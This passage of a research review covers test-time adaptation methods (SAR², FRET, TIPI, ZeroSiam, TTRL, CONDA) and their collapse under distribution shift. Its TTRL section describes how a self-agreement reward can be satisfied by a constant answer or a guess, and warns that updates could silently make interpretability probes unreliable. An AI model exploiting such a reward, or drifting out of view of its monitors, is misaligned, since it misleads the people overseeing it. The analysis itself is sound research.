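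PeTTA's divergence measure groups features by predicted class, so it can miss a flip, as can other measures that use class means computed from pseudo-labels. Its output anchor detects the flip because the original model still makes the same prediction for the same image. But the anchor constrains only the class probabilities, and it preserves the original model's mistakes. If the original model misclassifies a lorry in fog as a bus, the anchor loss pulls the adapted model towards "bus".

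Almost all the evidence from long streams is about accuracy. Sójka and colleagues also tracked the features' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. It fell sharply when methods with moving teachers collapsed and stayed high with frozen teachers. A low effective rank means the features are redundant, which is a useful sign of collapse, and SAR² acts directly on this redundancy. But low redundancy doesn't guarantee that features keep the same meaning, a limitation that also applies to VICReg's covariance term.

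Only a full reset restores the features exactly. Immediately afterwards, the encoder is the same one an old probe was fitted to, so the probe works as well as it would on a frozen model, though it may still work badly in fog. Its readings can then drift for another 1,000 steps, and RDumb's accuracy does not measure how far.

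## SAR²: decorrelating features while the model adapts

Unlike resets and weight anchors, which act on the weights, SAR² penalises redundancy among the features while the model adapts. This makes it the closest test so far of VICReg-style regularisation in deployment. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) develops it from SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation), the group's earlier attempt to stabilise Tent.

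### Redundancy and inequity

Redundancy is the total squared correlation between different features:

R = (1/(D − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

D is the number of features and C_ij is the correlation between features i and j across a batch. R is 0 if no two features are correlated and D if all the features are copies of one another. VICReg's third term uses covariances, which shrink when the features shrink, while correlations don't. SAR² has no counterpart to VICReg's variance term.

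Inequity measures how far the features lean towards particular classes. The system averages the feature vectors, passes the average μ through the head h, and computes

I = log K − H(p′), where p′ = softmax(h(μ))

K is the number of classes and H is the entropy. If all classes contribute equally, their average should not look like any one of them, so the head should give every class the same probability and I should be 0. If the head assigns the average to one class with certainty, I reaches its maximum, log K.

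In the four-point example, R and I both start at 0. Adding (3, 0) to every point does not change R or VICReg's loss, but the head now assigns the average point a 95% probability of being in the positive class, and I rises to 0.50. Swapping the two features, flipping the first feature or exchanging two inputs leaves both R and I at 0.

Niu and colleagues tracked redundancy and inequity while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to images with Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the model adapted successfully and both measures stayed within a stable range. At severity 5, both were already higher before the first update. Redundancy stayed level while accuracy was still improving, then rose sharply as the model collapsed. Inequity was an earlier sign of collapse because its growth accelerated during the first updates. With a vision transformer, redundancy at severity 5 fell for a while before rising sharply.

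The damage before adaptation also grows faster than the severity. In the transformer, redundancy rose by 3.1 between severity levels 1 and 2 and by 97.9 between levels 4 and 5.

The class that the frozen model favours at the average feature vector often predicts which class the model will collapse to during adaptation. In most of the eight cases that Niu and colleagues examined, Tent later assigned that class to every image. For fog, it was class 974, which is "geyser" in the usual zero-based ImageNet numbering. In experiments by Nielen and colleagues, the model also collapsed to "geyser" on foggy images.

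These observations don't prove that redundancy and inequity cause the collapse, since both could be symptoms of the same severe noise. A further experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers reduced the two measures for a few steps, then ran Tent on Gaussian noise as before. Tent scored 2.6% without this preparation, 16.3% after four steps and 33.5% after six. But the preparation may also have made the model more accurate at the start, so the result doesn't isolate the features' effect on stability.

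Niu and colleagues found that adapting the ResNet with Tent increased the share of its features with an average absolute value below 0.01 from 0.9% to 32.7%. An old probe that read one of those features would receive almost no signal. Features this close to zero also make the redundancy formula unstable, because it divides by each feature's spread. For this network, they therefore subtract each vector's average across its features, instead of each feature's average across the batch. As a result, they no longer penalise exactly the correlation defined above.

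### Why a deployment batch is not enough

Researchers who train an encoder from scratch can fill each batch with varied images, but a deployed system has to use whatever arrives. If only one image arrives, every feature equals its batch average, so its variance is zero. VICReg's variance term is then at its maximum, but its gradient is zero because that gradient is proportional to the feature's distance from the average. The correlations between features are undefined, since calculating them means dividing zero by zero.

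A batch from one class causes a different problem, because the variance term pushes its features apart until each has a standard deviation of 1. If a car follows a convoy and its camera records 64 lorries in a row, the head works best when the lorries' features stay close together. Inequity would also be misleading, because the average of those features should resemble a lorry's.

Such batches are common in video. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested the same clips in several orders. An existing method, BATCLIP, was the most accurate on randomly mixed batches but far less accurate than the paper's own method when the clips arrived class by class.

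Batch normalisation has the same weakness because it estimates averages and spreads from the current batch. Tent lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 18.0% to 2.1% when pictures arrived in class order, and to 0.1% when they arrived one at a time. Accuracy was 2.3% when batches of 64 mixed all 15 corruptions, compared with 42.6% when Tent adapted to each corruption separately. Larger batches helped, but accuracy reached only 16.4% with batches of 1,024.

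Niu and colleagues therefore use networks that normalise each image on its own, either a ResNet-50 with group normalisation (ResNet50-GN) or a vision transformer with layer normalisation. This removes the dependence on the batch, but Tent can still collapse.

### One centroid per class

SAR² applies its penalties to class averages, called centroids, instead of individual pictures. For each class i that the model predicts in the current batch, the system averages the features of the pictures assigned to that class, giving c_i. It also keeps a bank with one stored centroid per class and updates the entry:

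c̃_i ← 0.1 c̃_i + 0.9 c_i

To compute R and I, the system takes the fresh centroid for each class in the batch and the stored one for every other class. The 64 lorries now count as one vector, so the penalties don't push them apart. If the batch is a single picture, it serves as the centroid of its predicted class and the bank supplies the rest. The bank starts empty, and the model makes no updates until at least 100 classes have a centroid.

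For classes that keep appearing, the bank's entries change quickly, retaining 10% of their old value after one update and 1% after two. The bank also contains no features from before deployment, so it cannot anchor the model to the original encoder.

Entries for absent classes have the opposite problem, because they don't change when the encoder does. If the last bus passed an hour ago, its centroid comes from an older version of the encoder, and R compares it with centroids from the current version. *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) identifies this misalignment as a weakness of static class averages. Its method instead stores small synthetic pictures and re-encodes them as the model changes. *BP-TTA* (2026) stores real pictures with pseudo-labels and uses them to build balanced batches. SAR² needs less storage and keeps no pictures, which may matter for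 privacy, but it can't refresh an old entry until the model predicts that class again.

### The objective and its coefficients

SAR² minimises

L = S(x) E^SA(x) + α R^SA + β I^SA

E is the prediction entropy, as in Tent. S(x) is 1 if that entropy is below 0.4 log K and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 classes, the threshold is 2.76 and the maximum entropy is 6.91. Niu and colleagues found that a few noisy pictures with very large gradients disrupt adaptation. Gradient size varies too much between models and corruptions for a single cut-off to work, so they filter by entropy, which removes many of the same pictures.

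The label SA marks a sharpness-aware update. The system finds the small change in the weights that would raise the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

ε = ρ ∇L/‖∇L‖, then θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t + ε)

with ρ = 0.05 and a separate ε for each of the three terms. This favours regions where the loss is flat, so a bad update from a picture that passed the filter does less harm.

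SAR² updates the same scales and shifts as Tent, except those in the last group of ResNet layers and the last three transformer blocks, which stay frozen. SAR also restores the original weights if the running average of the entropy falls below 0.2, a sign of collapse. Across all the experiments, this happened three times with SAR and never with SAR².

The coefficient β is 50. α is 1,000/D in the main text (about 0.5 for the ResNet and 1.3 for the transformer) but 1,000 in the appendix. The two would agree if the appendix's version of R included an extra division by D. This is worth checking before reproducing the method, because α affects accuracy. On Gaussian noise, with the redundancy penalty alone and α on the appendix's scale, accuracy was 34.2% at α = 10 and 41.7% at α = 1,000, compared with 33.1% for SAR.

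The objective makes collapse onto one class very costly. If every input had the same features, the head would make the same prediction p for each input and for their average. Without the filter, the entropy and inequity terms would then add up to

H(p) + 50 (log K − H(p)) = 50 log K − 49 H(p)

For 1,000 classes, this is 345 when the model is certain of one class and 6.9 when it gives every class the same probability. A model that is confident about each picture but has a neutral average feature vector scores close to 0. The filter weakens this argument because it discards very uncertain predictions. If a model became equally unsure about everything, there would be no entropy loss or inequity to correct it, and redundancy could not correct it either, since constant features have no defined correlation.

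Averaging features before the head, rather than predictions after it, matters when there are many classes. CAMA, by Kang and Guo, constrains the batch's average prediction, as does *SPeaR* (2026), which adjusts a frozen classifier through small added modules. With a batch of 64 pictures and 1,000 classes, the average prediction can be uniform only if the 64 probabilities for each class add up to 0.064, so no picture can have a confident prediction.

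Suppose instead that the 64 pictures belong to different classes and each has a score of 20 for its own class and 0 for the rest. Each picture's own class then has a probability above 99.99%. With a linear head, the scores at the average feature vector are only 0.31 for the 64 classes and 0 for the others, so p′ is almost uniform and inequity is 0.004.

Averaged over both networks, Tent scored 36.5%, with a gap of 35.5 points between the models' confidence and their accuracy. Adding a penalty on the average prediction raised the score to 46.0% and reduced the gap to 14.2 points. Adding inequity instead raised the score to 54.1% and reduced the gap to 6.2 points.

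### Accuracy on difficult streams

The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with ResNet50-GN. Images arrive in class order in both columns. The model starts afresh for each corruption in the first column and keeps its updates through all 15 corruptions in the second. DeYO and ReCAP are later versions of entropy minimisation that use additional tests to choose which images to learn from.

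| Method | Class order | Class order, continuous | One picture at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Tent | 22.0% | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| SAR | 37.2% | 27.4% | 34.5% |
| DeYO | 43.9% | 9.7% | 44.4% |
| ReCAP | 45.8% | 21.3% | 46.4% |
| SAR² | 51.7% | 49.3% | 53.8% |

The second column is the strongest evidence that SAR² prevents collapse. The earlier methods in the table all end up below the frozen model, while SAR² loses only 2.4 points compared with fresh starts. On pixelated images, the fourteenth corruption, SAR scored 0.9% and SAR² scored 57.3%. ROID, which mixes in some of the original weights after every step, was just as steady, at 39.5% and 39.6%, but much less accurate.

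The advantage is smaller with the vision transformer. In class order, SAR² scored 64.6% and ReCAP 63.0%, and on the continuous stream they scored 63.4% and 61.1%. SAR² also did better than SAR on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. There it raised the ResNet's accuracy in class order from 42.9% to 48.4%.

Each penalty helps on its own. Averaged over the tests of class order, mixed corruptions and single pictures, the transformer scored 57.1% with SAR, 62.8% with the redundancy penalty added, 61.1% with the inequity penalty added instead, and 64.4% with both. But SAR² also uses a learning rate four to five times as high as SAR's. The penalties may make that higher rate safe, but the headline comparison between SAR and SAR² can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the learning rate.

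SAR² takes about twice as long as SAR. On one V100 graphics card, Tent took 110 seconds to process 50,000 pictures, SAR took 115 and SAR² took 226. SAR runs its second, sharpness-aware pass only on the 12,710 pictures that pass the filter, but SAR² runs it on all 50,000. A lighter version of SAR² took 163 seconds and lost 0.4 points of accuracy.

Hwang and colleagues independently confirm that SAR deteriorates in a continuous test, where its accuracy fell from 44.5% on the third corruption to 1.9% on the last. They didn't include SAR² in their comparison. Niu and colleagues tested SAR² on a single pass through the 15 corruptions. ETA also seemed stable in a test of that length but collapsed on the much longer CCC streams, so it is unknown whether SAR² would remain stable over millions of pictures.

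### FRET and the limits of plain decorrelation

You, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FRET*, also found that redundancy rises with the severity of corruption, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. Their simple method, S-FRET, minimises redundancy directly on each batch, with no entropy loss, pseudo-labels or bank:

L = ‖Z̃ᵀZ̃ − I_d‖₁

Z̃ has one row per picture and one column per feature, with each column scaled to length 1. I_d is the identity matrix, and the loss adds up the absolute values of the entries. Unlike SAR²'s standard measure, the FRET loss does not subtract each feature's average. If we add (3, 3) to every point in the four-point example, the features are still uncorrelated and R is 0, but the two columns now have a cosine similarity of 0.9, which makes the FRET loss 1.8. S-FRET therefore penalises features that are always positive together, even if they vary independently.

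S-FRET raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 14.7% to 29.1%. Most of this gain came from recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics, which gave 27.6% without training. S-FRET improved a vision transformer more, raising its accuracy from 39.8% to 60.4%.

Niu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they minimised redundancy alone. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 52.5% with their transformer and from 30.6% to 49.1% with ResNet50-GN, but only from 31.5% to 32.9% with batch normalisation. (The 31.5% baseline appears to include recomputed statistics, since the frozen network's accuracy is 18.0% elsewhere in the paper.) So decorrelation can improve accuracy without an entropy loss, though it may add little once batch normalisation has re-centred and rescaled each feature.

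You et al. say that S-FRET fails under label shift because its loss uses no class information. When a few classes dominate a batch, the features that identify them rise and fall together, and the loss penalises this as redundancy. If most of a batch is lorries, features for large wheels and high cabs are active in the same pictures, and S-FRET decorrelates them although the head needs both.

The explanation is plausible, but the reported results support it only weakly. On CIFAR-100-C, S-FRET's accuracy fell from 48.5% with balanced classes to 46.6% when the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The accuracy of a method that only recomputes the normalisation statistics fell slightly more, from 48.3% to 46.1%. Much of S-FRET's drop may therefore come from batch normalisation, which S-FRET also uses.

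Their second method, G-FRET, adds class information using pseudo-labels. It moves each feature vector towards the average for its predicted class and away from a second vector built from the correlations between features. It also minimises entropy. Under the same imbalance, its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. On ImageNet-C with ResNet-18, G-FRET reached 36.8%, which was higher than Tent (35.4%) but lower than SAR (38.6%) and EATA (39.2%).

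### Features that ought to correlate

SAR²'s accuracy is evidence about its features because the head stays frozen. The model can reach 51.7% only if many pictures still produce features that the head classifies correctly. This is stronger evidence of stability than studies that fit a new classifier after each update can provide, but it covers only the information in the features that the head uses.

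Wrong pseudo-labels also distort the centroids, as they do other statistics built on pseudo-labels. If the model classifies lorries in fog as buses, their features enter the "bus" centroid, and neither penalty can correct the mistake.

Other methods tie the features more closely to the original model. SPeaR adds a penalty at several depths of the network to limit how far the features move from the source model's. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the direction in which source features become denser. The method pushes features away from dense regions during pre-training to prevent collapse, then reverses the direction of the push during deployment to pull them back. This adds a reference to the source data, but a picture's features could still land in the dense region of the wrong class.

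*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that feature-level penalties such as SAR²'s depend on suitable assumptions about the features. SAR² assumes that features should be uncorrelated, but features that represent real properties are often correlated. Suppose one feature detects wheels and another headlamps, and the bank contains cars, buses, lorries, cats, dogs and deer. Both features are 1 for the three vehicles and 0 for the three animals. Both are correct, but their correlation across the centroids is 1, which makes them maximally redundant.

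An update could reduce this correlation to 0.33 by making the headlamp feature respond to cars, buses and deer. The head can still recognise vehicles from their wheels, and it may become more accurate because the altered feature now helps to tell deer from cats and dogs. But a probe for headlamps would wrongly detect them on every deer and miss them on every lorry. Nobody has shown that SAR² makes changes like this in a real network. Niu and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and class separation, and You and colleagues concentrated on accuracy and class separation. Neither group tested whether an individual feature still detected the same property after adaptation.

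## ZeroSiam: unequal branches against collapse, in image classifiers and language models

SAR² keeps Tent's entropy loss and adds penalties on the features. Other methods resist collapse without a feature penalty, either by replacing the entropy loss or by blocking some of the gradients that reach the encoder. *TIPI* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2023) replaces entropy with an invariance loss, which trains the model to make matching predictions for a picture and slightly altered copies of it.

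### Agreement in place of entropy

TIPI changes each pixel of a picture x by at most 2 parts in 255. It uses one gradient step to look for the copy x′ whose prediction differs most from the original's, then reduces the difference:

L = KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x))

TIPI treats p(x) as a constant (a stop-gradient), so gradients pass only through the altered copy. Like Tent, it adjusts only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers.

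The argument for this loss is a bound on the model's error. Let h(x) be the largest divergence between the predictions for x and for its altered copies. If the alterations preserve all information about the label, then

error on deployment pictures ≤ average of √(2h(x)) + error on altered pictures

where error is the distance between the true and predicted class probabilities. If the alterations turned foggy pictures back into clear ones, and the model still classified clear pictures well, the second term would be small. Reducing h would then guarantee good predictions in fog. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such alterations are rarely known. Tiny pixel changes don't remove fog, so in practice the second term is still the error on foggy pictures, and the bound promises little.

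The experiments are more persuasive, especially with small batches. With two images per batch on CIFAR-10-C, the frozen model scored 56.5%, Tent 17.4% and TIPI 78.6%. With batches of 200, Tent and TIPI scored almost the same, 81.4% and 81.5%. On ImageNet-C with batches of two, averaged over all severities, the frozen model scored 39.5%, Tent 0.8% and TIPI 45.2%. Part of Tent's failure comes from batch normalisation, since recomputing the statistics from two images, with no gradient step, gave only 13.9%. TIPI takes about twice as long as Tent.

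A model that gives every picture the same prediction has a TIPI loss of zero, so the loss alone doesn't rule out collapse. Nguyen and colleagues argue that without the stop-gradient, the network would easily collapse to a constant output.

### SimSiam's two branches

SimSiam, a self-supervised method that Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He introduced in 2021, has no variance term like VICReg's. Its encoder turns two views of a picture into vectors z₁ and z₂, which it then treats asymmetrically in two ways: a small extra network, the predictor h, processes only z₁, and a stop-gradient prevents gradients from passing through z₂. The loss measures the distance between h(z₁) and z₂. The two views then swap roles.

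A constant output can still satisfy this loss, because the distance is zero if every picture gives the vector c and the predictor maps c to c. The asymmetry therefore leaves the collapsed solution in place but changes how training moves through the possible solutions. In practice, SimSiam collapses without the stop-gradient.

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies this asymmetry to entropy minimisation. A deployed classifier normally makes one prediction per image, so it has no second branch to compare, and encoding a second view would slow it down. ZeroSiam therefore creates both branches from a single feature vector.

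### A predictor in front of the frozen head

The encoder computes z once. The target branch passes z straight to the frozen head g, and the online branch passes it through a predictor h first:

p^r = softmax(g(z)) and p^o = softmax(g(h(z)))

The predictor is a single matrix that starts as the identity. The loss is

L = H(p^o) + α [KL(p^o ‖ p^r) + KL(p^r ‖ p^o)]

with α = 1 and p^r treated as a constant. The first term makes the online prediction more confident, and the second keeps it close to the target prediction. Gradients update the predictor and, through the online branch, the encoder's scales and shifts. The system gives p^r as its answer, so the head still reads the encoder's own features.

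At the first step, the two branches are identical and the alignment term has no gradient, so the encoder receives the same update as it would from Tent. The predictor then starts to differ from the identity, because enlarging the scores quickly lowers entropy.

For example, suppose one picture has a score of a = 1 for "vehicle" against "pedestrian", so p^r = 0.73, and the predictor multiplies this score by a number that starts at 1. Gradient descent pushes the online score by an amount proportional to

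a p^o (1 − p^o) − (p^o − p^r)

This push is 0.197 at the start. It falls to 0.063 when the predictor has raised the online score to 1.5, and to −0.045 at 2, where the update lowers the score. The encoder receives the same push multiplied by the predictor's current value. If the encoder's only weight is the score itself and the predictor learns ten times as fast, the target score settles at about 1.1, a probability of 75%. With Tent, the push is positive at every positive score, so the score would keep rising.

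The model can then no longer easily reach a constant, certain output, because the predictor absorbs most of the pressure towards confidence and the alignment term cancels the rest. But this process doesn't use the right answer, so if the picture shows a pedestrian, the model is still wrong, with 75% confidence instead of nearly 100%.

### The theorem and its conditions

If both branches assign every picture to one class with certainty, the entropy and the alignment term are both zero, which is the lowest value the loss can take. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that the asymmetry "inherently rules out collapsed constant solutions as valid minima".

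Their theorem states that the online branch's entropy stays above some positive minimum. The proof assumes that the target branch has not collapsed and gives each of the K classes a probability of at least δ, which is close to assuming the result. It also treats each update as lowering the loss, although the update ignores its own effect on p^r. Finally, it needs a large enough α. With a sign in the printed formula corrected, the condition is

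α > H₀ / [−log(1 − (K − 1)δ)]

where H₀ is the entropy before adaptation. The denominator is a lower bound on the entropy of any prediction that gives every class a probability of at least δ. The proof assumes that the prediction before adaptation is of this kind, so the denominator cannot exceed H₀. The condition therefore always requires α to be greater than 1, and Chen and colleagues use α = 1. With ten classes, one at 91% and nine at 1%, α would have to exceed 5.3.

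The evidence for ZeroSiam is therefore experimental. When Tent adapted a ResNet to snow, the network's scores grew rapidly and pointed increasingly towards one class. ZeroSiam slowed both changes. Its predictor moved further from the identity when the stream was more dominated by particular classes. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the predictor absorbing bias that would otherwise enter the encoder.

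ZeroSiam also rescued models that Tent had already collapsed on four of seven corruptions, but only when the predictor started from random values instead of the identity. This result fits a loss under which training rarely collapses a healthy model but can leave a collapsed one as it is.

### Which parts matter

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with pictures in class order.

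| Method | ResNet50-GN | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 22.0% | 47.3% |
| ZeroSiam without the stop-gradient | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| ZeroSiam with a fixed random predictor | not reported | 60.7% |
| ZeroSiam | 51.6% | 64.1% |

Without the stop-gradient, ZeroSiam does worse than Tent. A fixed random predictor provides most of the gain, so the difference between the branches matters more than what the predictor learns. A deeper predictor gave 64.0%, no better than a single matrix.

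ZeroSiam's higher learning rates in these tests don't explain its improvement over Tent. In a separate test that kept the encoder learning rate the same, the ResNet scored 51.4% with a trained predictor and 14.3% with the predictor fixed at the identity, which makes the method equivalent to Tent.

SAR² scored 51.7% and 64.6% in the same setting, and its paper gives the same figures as ZeroSiam's for the frozen model and Tent. The two methods are therefore about equally accurate on class-ordered streams, though SAR² leads by two points with the ResNet when pictures arrive one at a time. ZeroSiam is much faster, processing 50,000 pictures in 193 seconds, the same time as Tent, whereas SAR² took about twice as long as Tent on different hardware. ZeroSiam also needs no bank of class averages.

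The largest gains come from small networks. On noisy pictures in class order, a small vision transformer scored 1.8% when frozen, 0.1% with DeYO and 26.5% with ZeroSiam. Across five networks in class order, ZeroSiam averaged 52.9% and DeYO 43.1%. With one picture at a time, the averages were 52.5% and 44.0%. (The paper's averages for Tent and SAR in the single-picture test are unreliable, because their entries for the small transformer repeat the frozen results of two other networks.)

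ZeroSiam's lead is narrower on a stream that mixes all 15 corruptions, where it averaged 44.2% accuracy and EATA 42.9%. DeYO was more accurate than ZeroSiam with the larger vision transformer, as was EATA with a Swin transformer. This stream has 750,000 images, a tenth as many as a CCC run. In another test, five passes through the same images raised the larger transformer's accuracy from 62.6% to 65.7% with ZeroSiam but lowered it from 47.9% to 41.3% with Tent.

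Chen and colleagues also adapted models using only pictures that the frozen model had misclassified, then tested them on all pictures. Averaged over the corruptions, ZeroSiam raised the ResNet's accuracy from 30.6% to 46.2%, while Tent lowered it to 13.4%. ZeroSiam's gain can't come from strengthening initially correct answers, because the frozen model had got every picture used for adaptation wrong. Chen and colleagues report in the appendix that accuracy improved in every condition, but their table shows the ResNet falling from 69.3% to 60.2% on brightened pictures.

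These results concern predictions, output scores and the predictor's weights, so they don't establish that the encoder's features kept their meaning. The target branch is also a weak reference for checking this, because it uses the current encoder. If an update flipped the first feature in the four-point example, the feature would flip in both branches and the loss would not change.

### Entropy minimisation in a language model

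Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Entropy minimisation can therefore use these probabilities as it uses class probabilities in an image classifier. Chen and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, while the model answered mathematics questions. They minimised the entropy of the first eight tokens of each answer and updated only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

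The paper reports percentages. Converted into numbers of correct answers, they are:

| Benchmark | Questions | No updates | Tent | ZeroSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 246 | 250 | 263 |
| CollegeMath | 1,200 | 300 | 290 | 315 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Minerva | 272 | 57 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 2,002 | 604 | 598 | 642 |

ZeroSiam's reported average gain is 3.9 percentage points, with each benchmark weighted equally. The set from AIME, a maths competition, has only 30 questions, so three extra correct answers raise its score by ten points. Weighting every question equally reduces ZeroSiam's average gain to 1.9 points and turns Tent's reported gain of 0.7 points into a small loss. ZeroSiam's improvement on Math-500 is more informative than its AIME result, but the learning rate differed between benchmarks, and a deployed system would have no labels to help choose it.

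### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Test-time reinforcement learning replaces token entropy with agreement between whole answers. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times. The system extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label y*. An answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches y* and 0 otherwise. The system then updates the model on 32 of the attempts so that it gives rewarded answers more often.

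With y* fixed, the expected reward is the probability that the model gives the majority answer. It is highest when all attempts agree, whether or not they are right. A model that answered "0" to every question would receive full reward, just as a classifier that always gives the same confident answer has no entropy.

The gains are nevertheless much larger than those from token entropy. The table shows the accuracy of single attempts.

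| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 35.6% | 46.7% | 29.1% |
| with TTRL | 40.2% | 68.1% | 83.4% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 23.3% | 48.6% | 30.8% |
| with TTRL | 10.0% | 32.3% | 63.7% | 34.1% |

AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Results depend strongly on the model. For example, Mistral-Nemo's score fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME but rose on the other two mathematics benchmarks.

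Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the same questions they used to test it, without the answers. It went through the AIME set 80 times. Memorising the majority answers can't explain all of the improvement, because training on one benchmark also raised Qwen's accuracy on the others. The trained model also became more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which had supplied the first pseudo-labels. Later votes became more accurate as the model improved.

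Higher accuracy after TTRL may reflect something other than correct majority votes. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite research on the risk of memorised or contaminated benchmarks, and studies in which models improved even with spurious rewards.

### Wrong majorities and long runs

Wang and colleagues note that the majority answer can be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative or because the model favours the wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that one attempt is right and m the number of attempts. The probability that the majority is wrong is at most e^(−2mγ²) if ρ is at least ½ + γ, and at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²) if ρ is at most ½ − γ.

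With 65 attempts, the majority vote is wrong at most 0.6% of the time if the model is right on 70% of attempts, but at least 99.4% of the time if it is right on only 30%. More attempts lower the first error rate and raise the second, and without outside information there is generally no way to determine which case applies.

Repeated updates can then remove correct answers that the model used to find. A common training objective is the sum of the rewards minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The optimum multiplies the reference probability of each rewarded answer by e^(1/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose τ = 1 and the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35%, and various others 25%, and only the wrong answer is rewarded. After one round, the wrong answer is at 64% and the right one at 21%. If the updated model becomes the new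 reference each time, three rounds bring them to 93% and 4%. If the original model remains the reference, they stay at 64% and 21%.

Wang and colleagues' method, PC-Dr.DPO, takes its reference from the previous step, much as CoTTA takes its targets from a moving teacher. It updates more cautiously when the vote is close, which helps with unrepresentative samples. But by the third round in the example, a wrong answer has 93% of the votes, so it looks reliable. The method also has a cache meant to reduce forgetting during long adaptation. PC-Dr.DPO matched or outperformed the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of models and benchmarks.

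Evidence about longer training is limited and mixed. Zuo and colleagues found that single-attempt and majority accuracy both kept rising while a small Qwen model trained on AMC. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by He and colleagues that documents failures and collapse in TTRL. Eighty passes through 30 AIME questions amount to only 2,400 presentations, so the early gains are weak evidence of how a model would perform after updating itself for months.

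Recent variants of TTRL differ in whether they keep its majority-vote reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards useful information about the other answers, and that the most frequent answer is not always right, especially on complex reasoning tasks. *TTRV* (2025), for models that read both pictures and text, rewards each answer according to its frequency and adds a reward for low entropy across the answers. *TTVS* (2026) keeps the majority-vote reward. All of these rewards come from the model's own answers, so a consistent mistake can still score well.

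Chen and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues evaluate their language models on their answers and do not test whether internal features kept their meaning. This matters for TTRL because its reward depends only on the extracted final answer. A solution that works through the algebra and one that guesses the same number from the wording both receive a reward of 1. An update could therefore weaken the features that represent the algebra, and make a probe that monitors them unreliable, without changing the reward.

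## CONDA: adapting through named concepts

CONDA (concept-based dynamic adaptation) leaves the encoder frozen and updates a later layer whose directions stand for named properties, such as "stripes" or "water". Most of the features discussed so far have no names, so it is hard even to ask whether they have kept their meaning. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, and the conference version is *CONDA* (2025).

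### A classifier that reads named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for a list of properties that people can understand, then predicts the class from those scores alone. In CONDA, the encoder φ is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as CLIP. It turns a picture x into d features. The concept bank C is a matrix with one concept vector per row, each of length 1. The concept scores v and the class scores f(x) are

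v = Cφ(x)

f(x) = Wv + b = WCφ(x) + b

where W and b are the weights of a linear head.

For example, a bird classifier might have the concepts "water", "trees" and "webbed feet", and a head that computes

2 × water − 2 × trees + 1 × webbed feet

A positive total means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". A duck on a lake scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, for a weighted total of 2.4. An engineer can see that the lake contributed 1.8 of this and the feet only 0.8.

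Choi and colleagues tested CONDA with three kinds of concept bank, each named here after its first author. The Yuksekgonul bottleneck trains a linear classifier to separate pictures with a property from those without it, and uses the classifier's weights as the concept vector. In the Oikarinen bottleneck, the language model GPT-3 proposes the concepts and CLIP helps find a vector for each. The Yeh bottleneck searches for the vectors that give the most accurate class predictions, so its vectors need not match any named property.

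### Three failures under shift

Choi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. Low-level shifts, such as noise and blur, leave the concepts in the scene unchanged. Concept-level shifts change which concepts accompany a class, for example when waterbirds appear on land.

Noise can distort the concept scores. If grain in the picture changes the duck's scores to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is −0.7 and the model classifies it as a landbird, although the duck is still on the lake.

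The head can also rely on the wrong concepts. A duck in a wood scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Those scores are correct, but the total is −0.8 because the head gives more weight to the background than to the bird.

Finally, the bank may lack a concept needed to distinguish two classes. Without "webbed feet", a duck and a pheasant in the same wood could have identical concept scores, and no head could separate them.

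### Three steps of adaptation

CONDA has three steps, one for each failure. On every batch, it runs all three, then makes its predictions and keeps the updated weights for the next batch.

The first step, concept-score alignment, moves the concept vectors. Before deployment, engineers compute the mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y of the concept scores for each class y, which describe a Gaussian distribution. This is a form of moment matching, applied to concept scores class by class. The distance of a picture from class y is

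D_y(x) = (Cφ(x) − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (Cφ(x) − μ_y)

For a batch of n pictures with pseudo-labels ŷ_i and K possible classes, the objective is

L(C) = (1/n) Σ_i log [ D_{ŷ_i}(x_i) / D̄_i ] + λ ‖C − C_s‖²

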